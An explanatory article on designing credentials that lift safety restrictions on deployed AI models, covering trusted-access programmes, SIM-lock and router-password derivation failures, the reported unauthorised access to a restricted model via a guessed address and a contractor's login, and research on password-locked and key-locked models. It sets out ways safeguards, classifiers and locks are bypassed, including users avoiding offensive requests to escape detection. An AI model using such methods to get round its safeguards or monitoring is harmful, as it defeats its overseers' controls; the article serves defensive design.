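# Designing credentials that lift safety restrictions on deployed AI models

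## What an override credential does and what it must withstand

Companies that run AI models for the public use safeguards to restrict what those models will help with. The model may be trained to refuse, a separate program may block the request or the answer, or the product may withhold a function. The developer lifts some of these restrictions for some users. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, needs help that the developer denies to nearly everyone else. An override credential is what such a user, or a program acting for them, presents to have a safeguard lifted or loosened. It can be a code, a key, a token, or a login to an account that the developer has approved.

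Override credentials pose much of the same problem as older systems, such as software licences and the codes that unlock a mobile phone from one network. Outsiders learned to compute some of those unlock codes. AI models add a complication because part of the safeguard is inside the model, where a login system cannot control it.

### Why developers lift safeguards at all

Defenders and attackers often send a model the same request, and the text alone doesn't show which of them sent it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could precede either a patch or a break-in. Developers therefore apply strict safeguards to the public and make exceptions for people they have checked. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on the company's generally available Claude models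 that block most cyber work. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI estimates that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones did, and concedes that they also hinder harmless users.

Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes AI models, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers for signs of work on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Before release, Anthropic ran them on a set of expert virology questions whose compilers had left out some clearly hazardous material. The classifiers still blocked either the question or its answer in 72.3% of cases. A working virologist would presumably be blocked every day. When Anthropic retrained the classifiers on newly found attacks, the share of questions they wrongly blocked in a graduate-level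 biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces the usual remedy, which is to give vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

Evaluators also need exceptions to measure how much a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) extracts, because they have to compare the jailbroken answers with what the model would have answered without the safeguards. Anthropic compared jailbroken answers to eight chemical-weapons questions with those of a "helpful-only" model, a version without the refusals. On one question, the jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 points for detail and the helpful-only answers averaged 9.6.

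A current example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). If Claude keeps blocking a security team's work, the team can apply, prove its identity and receive one of three tiers of access. On most products, an administrator then turns on that access for particular staff. The program loosens only the cyber safeguards and leaves those for biology in place. The login to an approved account serves as the credential, so users don't enter a special code. The login is backed by an entitlement, the provider's own record that the account may run with reduced safeguards.

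### What a switch can lift and what it can't

Classifiers run separately from the model, so the provider can lift them by routing a request around them. Newer classifiers are more closely integrated with the model. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes and can intervene, but these are still a separate component that the provider can turn off. Providers can also lift product limits by changing the routing. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, in early 2026 the company diverted high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, and users could regain access to the stronger model by joining the trusted-access programme.

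Trained refusals are different because they are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's access programme for security work, and its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model on a set of advanced requests, such as those for exploit chains and authentication bypasses. The model completed 1.5% of them with the public's safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on the same model and trained further, partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

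OpenAI ran this test internally on the sort of request that its ordinary models refuse, so the 2.0% doesn't describe everyday defensive work, for which OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue. The test also measures whether the model complied, not how good the result was. These limits don't matter much given the size of the gap, since removing the outer layer moved the figure by half a point and further training moved it by 93 points.

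So a credential meant to lift trained refusals has to select a different model, or one already trained to refuse less when it receives some signal. The user may not notice. On its current help page, OpenAI promises "reduced refusals" on ordinary models such as GPT-6 Sol once an approved customer turns Daybreak on for the request, but doesn't explain the mechanism. The same model name may cover different weights. Designers should know which layers the switch controls, or approved users will have a valid credential and still get refusals.

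### Where the check can happen

The safest place to check a credential is the provider's server, because the user has no direct access to it. When a request arrives with its credential, the server looks up what that account may do, then selects which classifiers to run and which model to use. In OpenAI's programme, a request can name a Daybreak tier, but it gets that tier's access only if the organisation has approval and has enabled the tier for the project.

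Some models run on the user's own device, such as a laptop or a laboratory machine with no network connection. The software around the model then has to check permissions without relying on a server, and the device's owner can open the device, read its storage and rewrite that software. Cryptography can stop the owner from forging a permission, but not from deleting the code that checks for one.

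The third place to put the check is the model itself. A developer can train a model to drop its refusals when a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The advantage is that the check goes wherever the weights go and needs no server. But anyone who sees the phrase can type it. The provider can't revoke one user's access without retraining the model for everyone, and the model keeps no record of who used the phrase. A model that drops its refusals when someone merely claims to be an authorised tester has the same kind of check, but without a secret.

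None of these checks restrains a person who holds the weights in unprotected form. That person can train the model further until it stops refusing and run it without classifiers, all without a credential. Anyone can do the same with weights as soon as a developer publishes them. Anthropic counts the theft of weights and the spread of a safeguard-free copy among its threats, and relies on securing the weights to prevent this. An override credential is therefore worth designing only where users can't extract the weights, either because they stay on a provider's servers or because they are held in hardware that protects them even from its owner.

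### Some cryptography in plain words

A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, from which the input can't practically be recovered. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. The results look random, but anyone who hashes the same input gets the same string. If an issuer creates a code by hashing a serial number, anyone who knows the serial number and the procedure can therefore compute the code. This method is called unkeyed derivation, and the serial number is a public identifier, meaning a number or name that others can read or guess.

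A keyed hash mixes in a secret. The standard form, HMAC, hashes the message together with the key and then hashes the result with the key again:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, m is the message, K₁ and K₂ are two fixed variants of the key K, and ‖ means "joined to". For example, the HMAC of "account-17" under the issuer's key is a code that the issuer can recompute at any time, but a stranger who knows only the account number cannot. A key used to generate many codes this way is a master key, and a thief who steals it can compute all of them.

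The issuer can draw the code from a secure random generator, which every modern operating system supplies, instead of computing it. Sixteen random bytes, written as 32 hexadecimal characters, make a code with no relation to any account or device. The generators used in games and simulations are unsuitable because their whole output follows from a starting value. If that value is the time of day, an attacker can try every plausible one.

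Entropy measures how unpredictable a secret is. A code that is equally likely to be any of N values has log₂ N bits of entropy, and each extra bit doubles the guesses an attacker needs. A random six-digit code has about 20 bits, and sixteen random bytes have 128. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would find the six-digit code in a thousandth of a second at most, but would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the sixteen bytes. Entropy depends on how the issuer chose the code, not how it looks. A twenty-digit code derived from a serial number by a known procedure has no entropy for someone who knows the serial number.

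A public-key signature uses two keys, a private one that signs and a public one that checks. If the issuer signs the statement "account-17, cyber classifier off, until 1 March" and someone changes March to May, the check fails. An HMAC is riskier on devices because the software that checks it must hold the same key that produces it, so anyone who takes the software apart can produce new codes. Taking apart software that checks signatures reveals only the public key, which can't be used to sign.

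Last, a bearer credential works for anyone who has a copy. An ordinary API key, the string a program uses to identify itself to a provider, is one example, so a stranger who finds one in a public code repository can use it. The alternative is a hardware-held key, which stays inside a physical device and signs a fresh challenge at each login. OpenAI requires people who join Daybreak as individuals to use a hardware-held key, and doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager.

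### Assume that the design leaks

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Applying Kerckhoffs's principle to override credentials means assuming that the attacker has read the source code and design documents and has collected many old valid codes.

A secret key is easier to replace than a secret procedure. The procedure is in every copy of the software and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, and replacing it means rebuilding the scheme. A key is a few dozen bytes that the issuer can change in an afternoon, if the scheme allows for it. Designers can test a scheme by imagining that its design document became public tomorrow and listing what they would have to replace. If they would have to replace everything, the scheme's security depended on a procedure that thousands of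 people already had.

The principle doesn't require anyone to publish the design. The public version of Anthropic's safeguards report sensibly leaves out details that could help attackers, but the security of the scheme can't depend on keeping such details secret.

### Who will attack it

A credential is a second way past the safeguards, so it has to be at least as hard to defeat as they are. In a public challenge Anthropic ran on an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first question. Four of those people got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The answers they got were mostly less detailed than an unrestricted model's. Someone with a working credential gets the full answer without that effort, so the classifiers protect very little if a stranger can compute a credential in a minute.

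Attackers also have more and more to gain from obtaining an override credential. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers.

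Four attackers cover most of what can go wrong.

1. The stranger knows only public identifiers, such as account names, serial numbers and model names, and perhaps the format of a valid code. Strangers are numerous and their attempts cost them almost nothing.
2. The owner has the device on a bench, can read its storage and alter its software, and can try codes all night with no server counting the failures.
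3. The approved user passed the vetting honestly and then shares the access, by selling it, lending it to a colleague, building a product on it or leaving a key lying about. It needn't be voluntary: Anthropic weighs the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access.
4. The insider works for the issuer and can copy the master key, add a line to the database or approve a friend.

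Cryptography works well against people who have no credential, but it does much less about misuse by an approved user, whose credential is genuine. In its 2025 report, Anthropic treats the abuse of a trusted user's exemption, for instance through a stolen API key, as a separate threat. It judged this unlikely overall because it vets such users, monitors what they do and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. Anthropic is assessing its own defences here, but it is right to focus on what happens after a credential is issued. The remedy for insider threats is to give each insider little power. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or remove a user's account-security settings, so they can't be tricked or bribed into doing either.

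### The requirements

A scheme that is to hold against all four needs these properties:

1. Not derivable. Public identifiers, the full procedure and any number of other people's codes don't help anyone to compute a new one.
2. Not guessable. The code has enough entropy for the number of tries the attacker gets, which is small against a server that counts them and practically unlimited against a device on a bench.
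3. Bound to a holder. A copy fails in someone else's hands, or at least the issuer can tell whose copy it was.
4. Limited in scope and time. The permission names the safeguard it lifts, where it applies and when it ends.
5. Revocable. The issuer can stop one credential or entitlement before it expires without disturbing the rest.
6. Logged. Each issue, use and withdrawal leaves a record that the people involved can't quietly edit.
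7. Safeguards on when the check fails. If the credential is missing, malformed or expired, or the server can't reach its records, the user gets what the public gets.

Designers easily get the last of these wrong, because the failure is invisible until somebody exploits it. If Anthropic's output classifiers go down and harmful questions get answers instead of an error message, Anthropic considers that somewhat worse than having a universal jailbreak in circulation. Defaults matter as much as outages. On earlier OpenAI models, an approved customer's request that named no access tier received the highest one available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards to such a request. If safeguards stay on when something fails, an approved defender may lose access in the middle of an incident because a database is down, and a scheme has to plan for that without leaving the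 safeguards off.

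## How codes computed from public identifiers were broken

Mobile phone makers have issued override credentials for decades: codes that unlock a handset from one network. Many makers computed each code from the handset's serial number by a fixed procedure, so outsiders who learned the procedure could unlock every phone it covered. Makers of home routers made the same mistake with Wi-Fi passwords. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly found a restricted Anthropic model by predicting its address, although they also had help from someone with a valid login.

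### How a SIM lock works

A SIM lock limits a phone to one operator's SIM cards. Operators mainly use it to keep customers who bought the phone at a discount. 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, has had a standard for these locks since at least August 1999, the date of its *3G TS 22.022* (1999). A later version, *Personalisation of Mobile Equipment (ME)* (2016), describes the mechanism in detail.

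The phone stores the code of the permitted network and a marker that shows whether the lock is on. Whenever someone switches the phone on or inserts a SIM card, the phone compares the network part of the card's subscriber number with the stored code. If they differ, the phone allows only emergency calls. To remove the lock, the user types in a number called a control key. If it matches the phone's own copy, the phone turns the marker off.

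The same method works at five levels, each with its own key. For instance, an employer can lock phones to the company's SIM cards, and an owner can lock a phone to a single card so that a thief can't use it with another. An operator can also send the key by text message, but the phone still does the comparing. No server takes part in the decision, so anyone who wants to defeat the lock can work on the phone's checking mechanism in private.

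### Why makers computed the code

Someone must be able to produce the right key years after a phone leaves the factory, when a customer's contract ends or a repair shop has to reset a blocked phone. If the keys are random, the manufacturer has to record every one, keep the record safe, and send each operator the right keys. 3GPP counts the keys among the critical data that manufacturers must transfer and handle securely. It also provides a way to disable a lock permanently, and one reason it gives is that this removes the need to administer keys.

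A computed key avoids most of that work. The support desk types the phone's serial number and network into a program and reads out the resulting key, without needing a database. Makers rarely explained their choices in public, but this saving is the most likely reason they used computed keys.

The serial number is the IMEI, a fifteen-digit number that identifies a handset to the network. It's printed on the box, and the phone displays it when someone dials *#06#. The first eight digits are a model code and the last is a check digit, so only six digits distinguish phones with the same model code. The network code is also public, so a key computed from these two numbers has no secret input.

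### A toy formula

The following formula is invented, and no maker is known to have used it. It takes a fifteen-digit IMEI and a network code and gives an eight-digit key:

key = (7 × IMEI + network code) mod 100,000,000

The last part keeps only the final eight digits. For the made-up IMEI 123456789012345 and the network code 00101, seven times the IMEI is 864197523086415, adding 101 gives 864197523086516, and the key is 23086516.

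Without the formula, each guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right. If the phone blocks itself after ten wrong entries, the chance of getting in is one in ten million. Someone who knows the formula can compute the key with a single multiplication and get it right the first time, so the limit on wrong entries doesn't stop them. For that person, the key's entropy drops from about 27 bits to zero on every phone in the product line.

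A shared formula also reduces the attacker's work per phone. If an engineer needs 1,000 hours to work out the formula and the maker has sold ten million phones that use it, the work comes to about a third of a second per phone. With random keys, the same engineer could spend a week extracting the key from one phone and would then have to start again on the next.

This toy formula also gives phones with consecutive IMEIs keys that differ by exactly seven, a pattern that anyone who collected a few genuine keys would soon notice. Hashing the IMEI instead would hide the pattern, but anyone with a copy of the program could still use it to generate keys. Adding a "secret" constant doesn't help if every copy of the software contains it. A constant that only the maker holds is a master key, which is a better design but can fail in a different way, as it did with KeeLoq car remotes.

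### How the procedures got out

Engineers recovered some formulas by tracing the calculation in the phones' own software or in the service programs that repair shops used. Thieves and insiders supplied others. Most of the evidence comes from unlocking sellers and hobbyist forums describing their own trade, so it's rarely possible to tell how a particular formula was obtained.

Free calculators generated unlock codes for whole families of older Nokia phones and of Huawei's USB modems, the sticks that connect a laptop to a mobile network. Users entered the device's IMEI, chose the network if the formula needed it, and received the code. The manufacturer could use a new formula in its next model, but the devices it had already sold still accepted codes that anyone could now compute.

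According to the same trade, other makers generated their codes at random and kept them in a database. There was no formula to find, so a seller who wanted to unlock one of those phones had to get the code from someone who could look it up. A dishonest employee could still sell codes, and a thief who copied the database would have all of them. But an employee who sells codes one at a time has to query the database for each, and the company can log and limit those queries, which it can't do with a code calculator on someone else's website.

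Random codes don't protect a weak handset either, because someone who can read the key from the phone's memory, or change the marker from "on" to "off", doesn't need to compute anything. 3GPP wants both attacks to be impractical, and it lists methods criminals might try, including freezing the phone, baking it, and exposing it to magnetic fields or ultraviolet light.

### What the standard asked for

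Phone makers had guidance from 3GPP, whose security clause recommends that the control keys for the network, provider and company locks have at least eight digits, and allows up to sixteen. The keys should differ from phone to phone and be impractical to read out of the phone. The phone must also defend against repeated attempts, for example by blocking itself after too many failures or by waiting longer after each one. The same clause in Release 17 of the standard, 3GPP's *14 Security*, has identical wording.

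3GPP wants the keys to be "randomly selected or pseudo-randomly generated", but the clause doesn't forbid makers from computing them from the IMEI. A cryptographer would take "pseudo-random" to mean output that nobody can predict without a secret starting value. But a product engineer could take it to mean digits that look random, and so use the SHA-256 hash of an IMEI, which looks random and differs from phone to phone.

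3GPP was more careful about keys chosen by ordinary users. The owner picks the key for the lock that ties a phone to a single SIM card, and 3GPP says subscribers should be strongly encouraged to avoid obvious choices, such as part of their phone number. A manufacturer that computed keys from the IMEI was doing much the same thing for large numbers of phones.

Longer keys wouldn't have helped. A sixteen-digit key takes 100 million times as many guesses as an eight-digit one, but someone with the formula can compute either instantly. The specification for an override credential should therefore state plainly where the unpredictability comes from, for example by requiring that the code be drawn from the operating system's secure random generator and not computed from any identifier.

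### Router passwords

A new home router usually has a Wi-Fi password on a sticker, and the factory has to give each router a different one. Some manufacturers computed the password from the router's serial number or its MAC address, a hardware number that the router broadcasts and anyone in range can read without connecting.

In *Scrutinizing WPA2 Password Generating Algorithms in Wireless Routers*, Novella Lorente, Meijer and Verdult (2015), at Radboud University in the Netherlands, took apart the firmware, the software built into the router, to find the procedure that generated the default password. Novella (2015), presenting the research under the same title at a security conference that August, showed that an attacker who has the procedure can recover such passwords within minutes. The weakness lay in the factory-set password and not in WPA2, the Wi-Fi security protocol, which can only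 be as strong as the password it is given. Many other companies in various countries used the same routers, so Novella Lorente and colleagues thought the problem was industry-wide rather than one supplier's lapse.

They also described a way to instantly capture the exchange in which a device proves to the router that it knows the password. An attacker can then test passwords against the recording on another computer, where the router can't count or delay the attempts.

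Even when the input to the formula isn't fully public, the password can't have more entropy than the input. Suppose a factory computes a ten-letter password from a serial number with six digits the attacker doesn't know. The attacker runs all million possible serial numbers through the formula and tests the results against the recording. At half a million tests a second, roughly the speed of one good graphics card, this takes two seconds. Trying every possible ten-letter password at the same speed would take about nine years.

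Other researchers reported similar results in *In Stickers We Trust*, a 2016 talk at the Hack In The Box security conference. They copied the memory of a widely used modem and recovered the procedure that generated both its network name and its password. Their own version of the procedure took about 100 lines of code.

Extracting a router's firmware did not always reveal how its default password was computed. *CVE-2015-0558* (Novella, 2017), an account of Pirelli routers in Argentina, describes Novella's earlier attempt on Pirelli routers in Spain. He extracted the firmware and found a library full of references to key generation, but not the procedure for the default passwords. The factory had presumably computed the passwords on its own machines and written only the results into the routers.

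Keeping the procedure out of the device helps because it removes the first place an attacker would look, but it's a weaker defence than it seems. The procedure still exists at the factory, and probably at the internet provider's support desk. An attacker may also be able to infer a simple formula from a collection of stickers. If the factory already writes a finished password into each device, it could write a random one at almost no extra cost.

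### Guessing the address of a restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to a dozen launch partners, itself included, and around 40 other organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview wasn't a public model with its safeguards turned off, but the case is relevant because providers often lift safeguards by giving approved users access to a different model, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6-Cyber. They then have to keep everyone else from using that model.

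Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

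According to the Bloomberg article, as quoted in a forum post by Tymoteusz, the group made "an educated guess about the model's online location" based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. A data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI developers train their models, had revealed details of that format. One member of the group was also a contractor who had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software through a company that had hired them to evaluate those models.

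Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company added that it had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, says that by 28 April Anthropic had reported that the access was revoked and that it had no other access-control concerns.

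The intrusion seems well established, because a company can only revoke access that somebody had. The guessed address and the link to Mercor are less certain, because they rest on Bloomberg's reporting and Anthropic's statements don't mention either. The size of the group is also unclear. Bloomberg reported a handful of users, and Cal-CSIC, citing public reports, put the number at three.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the group needed the model's address and a contractor's login, and only the address could be derived. The model's name was public by then and the fixed naming format had already leaked, so the group could work out the address from them, just as someone can compute an unlock code from an IMEI and a formula. The contractor's login was a genuine credential that was misused, and improving how Anthropic generated names or codes would not have made it invalid.

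Press coverage sometimes blurred the two. The Next Web opened its article with the guess, but later also called the incident a vendor security failure. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach took only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". The contractor rightly comes first in that list. An address tells a computer where to send a request, and outsiders normally know it. The server is supposed to check whether the person making the request may use what is there.

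That check evidently let the contractor through. The vendor may have had legitimate access to Mythos and not restricted it to particular staff, or a login meant for evaluating other models may also have worked for this one. It isn't clear from public reports which happened. In either case, the remedy is an entitlement tied to a specific person and model, checked on every request. A long random address would have slowed the group down, but addresses end up in logs, documentation and browser histories, and people don't guard them like passwords.

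David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, saw a more basic problem in the number of people with access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*) that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. That number is an outsider's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, an unguessable address would have closed one route and still left thousands of people who could share their access on purpose or by accident.

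According to SiliconANGLE, the group used the model regularly but avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection. Monitoring only for dangerous requests would have missed the group, but checking whether this contractor had any reason to use this model might have caught it.

### What makes a code derivable

A stranger can compute a code if its inputs are public or easy to guess and the procedure is the same for everyone. Designers can prevent this by generating the code at random, so that there are no inputs to guess, or by computing it with a master key that is kept secret, so that outsiders can't carry out the procedure.

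A derivable code is easier to break when the attacker has the device that checks it. A phone or router that computes its own code has to contain the procedure, so taking one apart exposes the codes of all the others. An attacker who can test guesses privately also doesn't need the whole input, as the example of the six unknown digits showed. Moving the check to a server removes both advantages, but it doesn't make a derivable code secure. Someone who has learned the procedure from a former employee or a leaked document can send the server one correct code, and nothing about that request would look suspicious.

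An AI developer could make the same mistake without noticing. A company might lift a safeguard for anyone who presents the hash of their account ID, the model's name and the current month. A customer knows all three inputs, so anyone who learns the formula can compute this month's code for any account whose ID they know, and next year's codes too. The scheme could still pass a casual review, because the codes are long, look random, differ between customers and expire every few weeks. Replacing the account ID with an internal customer number would hardly help. If the company has 50,000 customers, the number adds less than 16 bits of uncertainty, and an attacker can list every possible code in well under a second.

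A designer can spot the problem by asking how support staff would recover a customer's lost code. If they can recreate it from the account number without a secret key or a stored record, so can anyone else who knows the procedure.

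## Secret phrases and keys built into the model itself

Several research groups have tried to build the check for a valid code into the model itself. They train the model to give restricted help when a secret is present and to refuse or answer badly when it's absent. One set of weights can then serve both the public and approved users.

Training a secret phrase or key into a language model only makes one kind of answer more likely when the secret appears in the input. The model has no equivalent of a website's password check, which compares what the user typed with a stored value and accepts only a match. Nobody can read through the model's weights to confirm that no other input has the same effect as the secret.

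### Password-locked models

The technique comes from backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain trigger appears. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a password as the trigger, hiding abilities behind it and then trying to recover them without it. They wanted to know whether a company that tests a model for dangerous abilities would find one that the model doesn't show when asked; they weren't trying to control access.

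Their training set has two parts:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

The model learns to imitate solutions to problems such as programming exercises. The training set pairs a problem that appears alone with a poor solution written by a much smaller model, and a problem that appears between two copies of the password with a good solution. Both groups contain the same kind of problem, so only the password predicts whether the solution will be good, and the model comes to depend on it.

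Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the locked models on good answers, without the password. On the tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. On the fault-explaining task, though, the retrained model stayed well below the level it reached with the password.

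Retraining on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. If a model has one phrase for cyber work and another for biology, someone who can retrain it may therefore unlock both by training on either. Even without good examples, when the researchers could only tell right answers from wrong ones, rewarding the right ones recovered most of the coding skill. This worked less well on maths, where the locked model produced too few right answers to reward.

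In an experiment with a toy task and very small models, locks trained in from the start took two to four times as many examples to remove, but they could still be removed.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to harden these models, so a purpose-built lock might resist retraining better. But the strong skill would still be in the weights, and the lock would only control when the model uses it. Retraining requires either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, so this finding is less of a concern for a provider that offers neither.

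### SudoLM: a key in the system prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, turned the idea into an access scheme. They wanted a model that would answer a licensed clinician's questions about prescription drugs but not the public's, since a clinician may otherwise get the same refusal as everyone else. The approved user puts a key in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The key is ten tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, picked at random from the model's vocabulary. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the key has about 150 bits of entropy, which makes guessing the whole key infeasible.

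The training data consists of questions with two candidate answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a restricted question with the key, the preferred answer is the full one and the rejected answer is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. For ordinary questions the full answer always wins. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss for restricted questions that carry the key:

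loss = −log σ( β log [p(good | key, x) / p₀(good | key, x)] − β log [p(bad | key, x) / p₀(bad | key, x)] )

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison with the earlier model counts. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the full answer and halves that of the refusal, the loss falls to 0.22. The same formula without the key covers the other cases, and the total loss adds them up.

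This loss rewards the model for treating inputs with the key differently from inputs without it, but does not specify how the model should treat a nearly correct key.

Liu and colleagues tested the scheme on two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on Llama 3 8B. One test restricted all of medicine, using questions from an online forum where doctors reply to patients. With the key, Llama 3's answers scored 92.5 out of 100, slightly better than the 91.8 of a model trained on the same medical data without the lock. The lock only slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 65.2 to 63.9.

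The second test protected facts about particular invented authors, and here the lock sometimes failed. Llama 3 correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 94.75% of the time, but a model that ignored the key entirely would score 90.91%, because most of the test questions weren't protected. The published precision and recall imply that Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 protected questions that came without the key, or 11%. The smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69 of them and the larger one about 5. The same calculation for the medical test gives a failure rate of around half a percent for Llama 3.

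The researchers tested robustness with ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens) and report that the models refused every time. They conclude that the model "strictly requires an exact key match", but the experiment doesn't support that because random keys are very different from the real one. The obvious test is the real key with one token changed, two tokens swapped or the last few missing, and they report no results for this. Perfect refusal of wrong keys is also hard to reconcile with the 11% of protected questions that Llama 3 seems to have answered with no key.

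### A phrase as a credential

Even if the model recognised its key perfectly, a phrase in the prompt would be a bearer credential that is unusually hard to keep secret. A website can store a hash of a password, but the model has to receive the phrase in readable form with every request. Any system that records prompts therefore records the credential too, including the provider's logs, the customer's logs, debugging tools, and any software between the customer and the provider.

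A key could also give the wrong people access by mistake, without being leaked. Suppose a hospital puts the key into the system prompt of an assistant meant for its doctors, and another department later copies that prompt into a chatbot for patients. Every patient then has the doctors' access without knowing that a key exists.

The key is also hard to withdraw, since changing it means retraining the model for everyone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed key works poorly where credentials change, and that a leaked key would open the protected knowledge to misuse. They suggest different keys for different levels of permission as future work. That would limit how much each key opens, but if a group shared a key, the developer still couldn't tell which member had passed it on.

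Another scheme uses a phrase that is easier to guess. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) consider a company that fine-tunes a model through an outside provider and worries that someone will steal the API key. They train the model to answer only after wake words built from its own name, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!". In their main recipe, 90% of the training questions begin with the wake words and keep their correct answers. The other 10% have no wake words, and their answers are replaced with "Sorry, I don't know." No question without wake words keeps its real answer, because such examples would teach the model to answer without them.

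Su and colleagues assume that the thief knows some phrase protects the model but not which one. If the phrase combines a short greeting with the model's name, the attacker has to guess only the greeting, because the name is public. With 1,000 plausible greetings, the phrase has about 10 bits of entropy, and someone with a stolen API key can try them all as fast as the provider accepts requests.

Their second argument holds even after a leak. A thief who resells the model has to address it by its owner's name in every request, which makes it awkward to pass the model off as someone else's. This is a reasonable way to mark ownership, but it doesn't stop a thief who only wants the answers. A reseller could also have a program add the greeting without customers seeing it.

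### Locket: locks that the provider attaches

He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) do without a secret phrase in *LOCKET*. They had in mind chatbot companies that might sell maths or coding as paid extras, and they set four criteria for any lock on a model's features. The lock should refuse requests for features the customer hasn't unlocked, leave the model's other abilities intact, resist both adversarial prompts and credential sharing, and scale to many features and customers. They judged that none of the password-based schemes they examined met all four.

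In Locket, the underlying model starts out unlocked. For each feature, the provider trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature while the adapter is attached. When a customer logs in, the server looks up which features they may use and attaches the adapters for all the others. For example, a customer who has paid only for coding gets the maths and summarising adapters.

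The loss used to train an adapter has two parts. The first penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions. The second prepares the model for attacks. For each restricted question, the training procedure searches for the small disturbance to the model's internal activity that would most encourage a real answer, then trains the model to refuse despite it.

Each adapter strengthens refusal, and when the researchers used existing methods to add several together, the model answered "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt. They solved this by capping the strength of the combined change in each layer of the model. They measure strength by the spectral norm, which is the most a change can stretch any input. If the combined change exceeds a set fraction of the strongest single adapter's strength, they shrink it to that limit. With a fraction of 0.8, two adapters of strength 1 that add up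 to 2 are shrunk to a combined strength of 0.8.

He and colleagues tested Locket mainly on two 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek models and Llama 3 8B, with four features: maths, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. Scores on locked features fell to zero, whether they locked one feature or all four. Most other scores stayed within a few points of the original. The main exception involved overlapping subjects. Locking general knowledge on Llama also cut its maths score from 28% to 22%. With six or seven features locked on one DeepSeek model, some locks partly failed, and the model correctly answered up to 12% of the questions in a locked subject.

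For comparison, the researchers built a password lock that makes the model refuse when the password is missing. Four kinds of automated attack got past that lock on DeepSeek's maths feature in 57% to 95% of attempts, depending on the attack. The same attacks got past Locket in 0% to 5% of attempts. The password lock also damaged the models. On Llama, locking maths with a password reduced the score on database queries from 88% to 1%.

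That comparison somewhat favors Locket, because Locket was trained against attacks, while Greenblatt and colleagues' password lock was neither trained nor intended to resist adversarial prompts. The measure is also crude, because it counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained no word of refusal such as "sorry", even if the answer was useless. But the gap is wide enough to rule out a plain password lock for any model that strangers can send prompts to.

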